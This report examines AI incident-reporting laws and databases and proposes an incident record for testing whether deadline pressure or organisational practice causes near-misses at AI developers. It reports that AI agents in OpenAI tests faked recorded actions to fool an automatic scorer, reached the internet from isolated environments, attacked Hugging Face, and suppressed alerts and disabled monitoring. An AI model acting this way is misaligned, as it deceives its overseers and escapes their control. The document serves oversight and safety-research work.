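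SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents so far. The attack killed and injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion of damage. Agents did fake some of their recorded actions, which might count as reportable deception. The exclusion for tests might not apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking, not deception. But METR found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers, and it is debatable whether catastrophic risk had increased.

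If the attack did qualify, a 72-hour limit running from 20 July would have expired on 23 July, and a 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, before either deadline, so the choice between them would have made no difference. The warnings of May and June matter more for explaining the attack, but by themselves they would probably not have met any of these definitions. Under all three laws, a regulator could receive a prompt and accurate report of an accident without learning of the near-misses before it.

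None of the three laws directly requires information about organisational context. SB 53 requires only four items on California's reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The last item would at least identify incidents in internal testing. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required the first three. Article 73 goes further by requiring a company to investigate after it reports, assess the risk and correct the problem. However, the duty depends on a causal link between the AI system and the harm, which directs attention to the system rather than the company's budget or schedule.

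From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, have independent auditors check each year that they follow their own safety framework, and set up anonymous channels for staff, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors could help test the pressure account by noticing whether safety checks become shorter before releases, but only if they look at more than whether each check took place.

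California still has decisions to make about how its law will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that those decisions will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already copied California's definition, so the gaps in that definition are likely to spread too.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Independent databases cover some of what the laws leave out. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and includes alleged "near harm" as well as harm. The AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could have caused harm. The OECD runs a monitor that finds cases in news reports, but it counts only those in which harm occurred, so it would leave out a near miss that the other two could include.

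All the AI incident databases depend heavily on what becomes public. A break-in at another company will probably reach the news, because the victim may announce it, as Hugging Face did. News of a test that someone stops in time will usually stay inside the laboratory. Sidhu and colleagues say that no widely adopted system exists for collecting AI near-misses, although other hazardous industries collect theirs routinely. A rise in entries may therefore come from more press coverage. The AI Incident Database also encourages submissions by ranking the people who send the most.

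Automatic monitoring inside companies would fill only part of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. According to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can do that, the log may be least complete for the events investigators most need to know about.

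Nobody has settled how to count AI incidents either. The events at Hugging Face could count as one incident, because they came from one set of tests, or as 700, because that many agents took part. A study of whether incidents cluster before releases would have to choose a counting rule in advance, because counting each agent separately would make one weekend in July the largest cluster on record.

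## Designing an incident record that can test the explanations

Researchers who want a record that can separate the effects of political pressure from those of organisational practice have to make several choices before events happen, including which counting rule to use. AI developers have few conventions to guide these choices. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), there is no agreement on how to analyse data about AI incidents or compare them over time. The design below would also suit a reactor or an airline, but an AI developer could probably adopt it more easily, because its software can log every run and its managers know when they plan to release each model.

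### Deciding what to count

Researchers should first set the *triggers*, the conditions that put an event in the record regardless of how important anyone thinks it is. Without them, people decide afterwards whether an event was serious enough to include, as the shuttle's booster project did with seal erosion. A manager close to a deadline then has a reason to decide that it wasn't. The French nuclear safety authority sets its reporting criteria in advance. Bizet and colleagues add that its inspectors can read a plant's paperwork on events that managers considered too minor to report, so they can check those judgements.

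An AI developer's triggers could include an agent reaching the internet from an isolated environment, using login details that nobody gave it, or disabling a monitor. Other triggers should cover staff decisions, such as letting a test continue after a severe alert. None of these triggers requires harm to occur, so they capture near-misses as well as accidents. A trigger for unauthorised internet access would have captured what OpenAI's agents did in late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

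Badly worded reporting triggers let incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, review reporting systems in nine American industries and give an example from data protection. Some state laws exempted the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. A trigger should therefore describe something observable, such as a connection to an outside address, and avoid terms that people can argue about, such as "loss of control".

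To measure exposure, a developer should log its runs by type, because a hacking test with the safeguards switched off is more dangerous than a spelling test. It should also record the number of near-misses as well as the rate, because a deadline that makes staff run three times as many tests causes more near-misses even if the rate per test stays the same.

### Recording some events automatically

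Some triggers should work without anyone filing a report, as automatic shutdowns did in the French study. At an AI developer, network equipment can log each attempt to reach an outside address, and the system that stores passwords can log each use of one. These logs are better evidence than the agents' transcripts, since METR and Redwood found that agents had faked some of the actions recorded there. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents file incident reports, with filters to remove spurious ones. Such reports could alert staff to events that nobody else saw, but they can't provide an independent count of incidents if agents sometimes fake their records.

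Automatic counts depend on the monitor's settings, so it would help if developers logged each decision to recalibrate their alert thresholds, as Sidhu and colleagues want. If a developer keeps its transcripts, researchers can also run the same version of a monitor over several years of them, so that changes in the monitor do not affect the count.

An incident record that combines several sources can capture nearly all incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed.

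### Dating the pressure

Evidence of pressure should come from documents dated before the event. After an accident, almost any company can find a deadline that somebody was worried about, and witnesses have reasons to blame or excuse their superiors. Useful sources include release schedules, staff rosters, budgets, instructions from senior managers or governments, and the dates of rivals' launches. The developer should add them to the record every week, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

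The schedule should show the planned release date as it stood each week, because near-misses can delay a release. A researcher who looked only at actual releases would miss the date OpenAI had planned for GPT-6.1 Astra, and might wrongly assume that near-misses in the weeks before that date happened without deadline pressure.

Rivals' launches are especially useful because the developer does not choose their dates. When a developer sets its own deadline, bad management could cause both a rushed schedule and many near-misses. A rival's surprise launch does not depend on how well the developer manages its project, so a rise in near-misses just after one would be better evidence of commercial pressure than a rise before the developer's own deadline.

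Each entry should also record where the demand came from. If a head of research tells a team to finish by Friday because a customer insists, the order passes on outside pressure. If the head of research simply picked Friday, the deadline is a planning decision and belongs under organisational practice. Often nobody will know, so the field needs an "unknown" option.

### Recording how the organisation responds

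The practice fields should list every waiver and every open warning. For a waiver, the record should give the dates of the technical analysis and the decision, to show which came first. For a warning, it should name the most senior person who received it and say whether that person could have stopped the work. Such an entry would have shown who was the most senior person at OpenAI to have been told about the agents' message board before tests restarted in July.

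Staff also need a way to record a warning without going through their own manager. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI explicitly provided for escalation or whistleblowing in theirs. The other developers may have internal channels that they do not describe in public.

Software can fill in some of the practice fields. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to keep a time-stamped log of deployment approvals, changes to safeguards, and changes to agents' access to tools. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend logging the policy rule that authorised each action an agent takes. They worry that workplaces come to treat failures as normal before anyone recognises them as hazards. With such a log, a researcher could count how often agents acted under an exception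 to the usual rules, and check whether exceptions rose slowly or jumped after a new deadline.

### Looking at quiet periods

If staff overruled an alert before a near-miss, that is weak evidence of what caused it unless investigators know how often staff overrule alerts and no near-miss follows. The record therefore needs to include a sample of periods without near-misses as well as the near-misses themselves.

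An AI developer could draw four ordinary runs at random for each run that set off a trigger. Four comparisons give roughly 80 per cent of the statistical information that an unlimited number would, so there is little reason to collect many more. The comparison runs should be of the same type as the run that set off the trigger, but they should not all come from the same week. Runs from the same week face the same release deadline, so comparing them would hide any effect it had.

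This design would cost more than ordinary incident reporting because companies would also have to keep records when nothing happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting is comparatively cheap because companies bear a cost only when an adverse event occurs, and because officials can ask for more documents when the event is more serious. Software could do most of the extra record-keeping at an AI developer, but a small chemical plant might reasonably decide that it was too much.

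### Judging causes and writing down predictions

The coders who classify causes should see each file only up to the trigger, without the outcome, and mixed with files from quiet periods, to guard against hindsight. One pair of coders could judge practice and another pair pressure, so that nobody stops looking for a deadline after finding a missed check. Hiding the outcome will not work for famous cases, because anyone who reads about 1,200 agents and a message board will recognise the Hugging Face incident. Most near-misses, however, are unknown outside the company.

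Written rules help coders agree. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, tells coders to mark misuse as "unclear" only where the material does not show how people used the system. A rule for pressure could similarly allow "unclear" only when schedules and rosters are missing. The paper's codebook also assigns each incident to a single layer of harm, but coders of causes need to be able to choose both pressure and practice.

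The record should keep the plain description of each event so that later researchers can reclassify it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most AI incidents under "other".

A second coder should independently classify a sample of the files. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) used this check on its ratings of how ready 20 AI governance methods were for use. A second rater assessed seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven items are too few for a precise estimate. Ansari reported both figures and had chosen the more lenient version in advance. A researcher who chose after seeing the results could have picked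 the higher figure.

Before anyone opens the record, supporters of each explanation should also write down what they expect to find and give a dated copy to an outsider. Someone who favours the pressure account might predict that agents will escape their environments twice as often per run in the four weeks before a planned release, and that the rate will fall within a month if the company postpones the release. Someone who favours the practice account might predict no change before a release or after a postponement, but a fall after the company decides who may stop a test. A structural theorist might expect near-misses mainly in tests where many agents interact, whatever the date. The predictions should specify which weeks count as deadline weeks and how to count an attack by many agents.

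### Who keeps the record

Managers who are under pressure or applying it should not be able to edit the evidence. A developer could send a copy of its logs to an outside custodian every day. For sensitive documents such as budgets, it could send only a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The custodian could not read the budget, but investigators could later check that the company had not rewritten it. A hash does not show that the company wrote the budget honestly or filed every document. Outside copies would also protect the record from the models, since agents at OpenAI had reportedly been able to suppress alerts.

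The custodian should probably not be a regulator. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them, and that people trust an agency more if it cannot punish them. This is why NASA receives pilots' reports on the FAA's behalf. But companies may not take part even if they trust the custodian. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, and only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. Some left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim expect that competition may make AI developers similarly reluctant, so a voluntary record could easily lack the companies under the most pressure.

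The table brings the fields together.

| Field | What it is for | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event and its dates | Preventing people from choosing events afterwards | An agent reaches the internet or disables a monitor |
| Exposure | Turning counts into rates | Number of runs, by type of test and safeguards in force |
| Who or what detected the event | Estimating the reporting probability | Network logs, compared with staff reports |
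| Pressure in each week | Testing whether near-misses follow it | Planned releases, on-call workload, budgets, rivals' launches |
| Origin of each demand | Separating outside pressure from bad planning | Contracts, board papers, managers' instructions |
| Waivers and open warnings | Measuring practice | Overruled alerts, exceptions to access rules, most senior person told |
| Shared cause | Preventing one fault from counting many times | Test batch, software version, computing environment |
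| Comparison runs | Showing how common the same conditions are when nothing happens | Four random runs of the same type |

### Correcting for unequal reporting

Automatic records allow researchers to correct for changes in how often staff report events. The hypothetical space agency from the first worked example had 25 per cent of its exposure in deadline weeks. The practice account predicted 25 per cent of its near-misses in those weeks, and the pressure account 50 per cent. Suppose that in another year the agency receives 40 reports, of which 13 come from deadline weeks. Taken at face value, they give a likelihood ratio of:

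2¹³ × (2/3)²⁷ ≈ 0.14

The reports therefore seem to favour practice by about 7 to 1.

Researchers then draw 20 automatically recorded near-misses at random from the deadline weeks and 20 from the rest of the year, and check how many of them staff also reported. They find 8 of the 20 from deadline weeks (40 per cent) and 16 of the 20 from other weeks (80 per cent). The probability of a report halves near a deadline. (The samples are the same size because the researchers chose them that way, so they do not show how common near-misses were.)

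The researchers can now work out what share of reports each account predicts, starting from 100 near-misses.

| | Practice account | Pressure account |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from deadline weeks | 25 × 0.4 = 10 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| Reports from other weeks | 75 × 0.8 = 60 | 50 × 0.8 = 40 |
| Share of reports from deadline weeks | 10 ÷ 70 = 1/7 | 20 ÷ 60 = 1/3 |

A report from a deadline week is 7/3 times as probable under the pressure account (1/3 ÷ 1/7). A report from any other week is 7/9 times as probable (2/3 ÷ 6/7). The corrected likelihood ratio is:

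(7/3)¹³ × (7/9)²⁷ ≈ 69

The same 40 reports now favour the pressure account by about 69 to 1. If staff reported 40 per cent of near-misses in deadline weeks and 80 per cent in other weeks, the 13 reports from deadline weeks imply about 33 near-misses and the 27 from other weeks imply about 34. Roughly half the near-misses therefore happened in a quarter of the exposure, as the pressure account predicted. Researchers should still base the calculation on the 40 reports. Treating the 67 estimated near-misses as observations would inflate the ratio to several thousand to one.

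The correction depends on the estimated reporting probabilities, which are imprecise with samples of only 20 events. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two probabilities is about 0.28 to 0.89. The evidence would favour pressure by about 2,900 to 1 if the ratio were 0.28, but practice by about 2 to 1 if it were 0.89. With 200 events in each sample and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to 0.42 to 0.60, and the evidence would favour pressure by at least 16 to 1 across that range. An AI developer that logs thousands of blocked connections could collect samples of that size.

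The correction also assumes that deadlines reduce reporting by the same proportion for near-misses that no software recorded. If they reduce it by more than half for those events, the corrected figure still understates the evidence for pressure.

### What existing proposals lack

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the 29 criteria in the OECD's form for reporting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues propose their own reporting template and monitoring guidelines, while Wei and Heim discuss how to set up the institutions that would receive reports. None of these three works was designed to compare political pressure with organisational practice as explanations of incidents.

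| Part of the design | Sidhu and colleagues | Perset and colleagues | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | Fit the form badly | Accepted as "hazards" | Recommended |
| Exposure | No | Breadth of deployment only | No |
| Automatic records | After deployment only | No | Outside their scope |
| Pressure | Release date of the model | No | No |
| Practice | Approvals, safeguards and tick-boxes | Human error and legal breaches | Outside their scope |
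| Quiet periods, blind coding and predictions | No | No | No |
| Custody | Tamper-evident logs | Not specified | Often a non-regulatory agency |

Sidhu and colleagues come closest to a usable form. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did without explaining why, which would suit coders who are not supposed to know the outcome. But reporters must name an affected party and a type of harm, and a near-miss may have neither. They choose causes from a list that includes "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps", so a team's carelessness and an investor's deadline could be recorded under the same heading. They can enter the release date of the model in the incident, but the date of the next planned release is usually more relevant to pressure. The monitoring guidelines apply only once a company deploys a system, so they would not have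 covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The OECD form makes only seven criteria mandatory, and the date of the incident is not among them. Without dates, nobody can test whether incidents cluster before releases. The form's nearest measure of exposure is a choice between a pilot project and narrow, broad or widespread deployment. The person who submits the report chooses both its severity and its cause. Inadequate monitoring by an operator counts as "human error", even if a budget cut had halved the number of operators. Perset and colleagues chose the criteria from 88 candidates in a scheme for classifying AI systems, two trackers of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. None of these sources was designed for investigating organisations, which may explain the gaps. The form does accept hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm, and countries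 may add their own criteria.

Wei and Heim are most useful on custody and near-misses, which they think people should be able to report without punishment. They leave out monitoring methods, documentation practices and safety culture, so they do not specify what a report should contain.

If a regulator could add only three fields to any of these forms, it should probably choose the next planned release date, the number of comparable runs that month, and the most senior person who had received an earlier warning.

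### Few events, and events that come in clusters

One laboratory may have too few near-misses for the test. If near-misses are three times as frequent in deadline weeks, as in the example, about 21 independent near-misses would typically give a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of pressure. If they are only 60 per cent more frequent, it would take about 120. Laboratories could pool their records, but only if they all used the same triggers. Broader triggers would also capture more events, though many of them would be too minor to be much use as evidence about accidents.

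Clusters create the opposite problem, because one faulty test environment can produce hundreds of near-misses in a weekend. The field for a shared cause lets researchers count such a group once. They can also check their result by shifting the calendar of deadlines along the log a week at a time, wrapping the end of the year round to the start. They then count how often a shifted calendar fits the near-misses as well as the true one. Shifting the calendar leaves each cluster intact. One year allows only 51 false positions, so even if the true calendar fits better than all of them, that would happen by chance about one time in 52. Several years of records would give a stronger test.

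### Lawsuits and manipulation

A file that lists release dates next to overruled alerts would be useful to a company's opponents in court. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. They also warn that firms that fear litigation may keep fewer documents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives developers a reason to be careful about what they write down.

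Legislators could protect the reports that staff write for the record while leaving schedules, budgets and messages as open to the courts as they are now. Staff could then be candid, and companies could not hide existing evidence by putting it in the record. Wei and Heim say that few reporting systems both help people learn and hold companies responsible, so regulators would still need a separate system for penalties. Managers could still avoid leaving written evidence by giving instructions by telephone.

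Managers may also manipulate the fields. Once they know that researchers count the weeks before a release date, they may call the date a "target" or leave it out of the schedule. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers exploited unclear rules about which defect documents they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified.

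Researchers should therefore prefer records that a company needs for other purposes, such as payrolls, bookings of computing time and delivery dates in customers' contracts, because these are harder to falsify without disrupting the business. Regulators should avoid rewarding companies for low incident counts, since Chinese officials seem to have adjusted reported deaths to stay below their ceilings once promotions depended on doing so.

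### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

Developers will not want rivals to see their release schedules. Aviation protects confidentiality by removing names, which works because many thousands of pilots file similar reports. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, so the date and type of a test could identify the developer. Removing the company's name would also stop researchers from matching near-misses to its release schedule, a drawback ASRS shares.

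The custodian could instead keep the matched data private, run analyses researchers specified in advance, and publish the results. Outsiders would have to trust the custodian. They would have more reason to if two research groups with opposing views could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement, and if the custodian published the full record after two or three years, when the release schedules would have lost most of their commercial value.

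Such an arrangement would need the developers' cooperation, and Wei and Heim warn that a relationship as close as the FAA's with airlines could raise concerns about regulatory capture in AI. A custodian that relied on developers for both funding and data would have a reason to avoid finding that commercial pressure had caused their near-misses.
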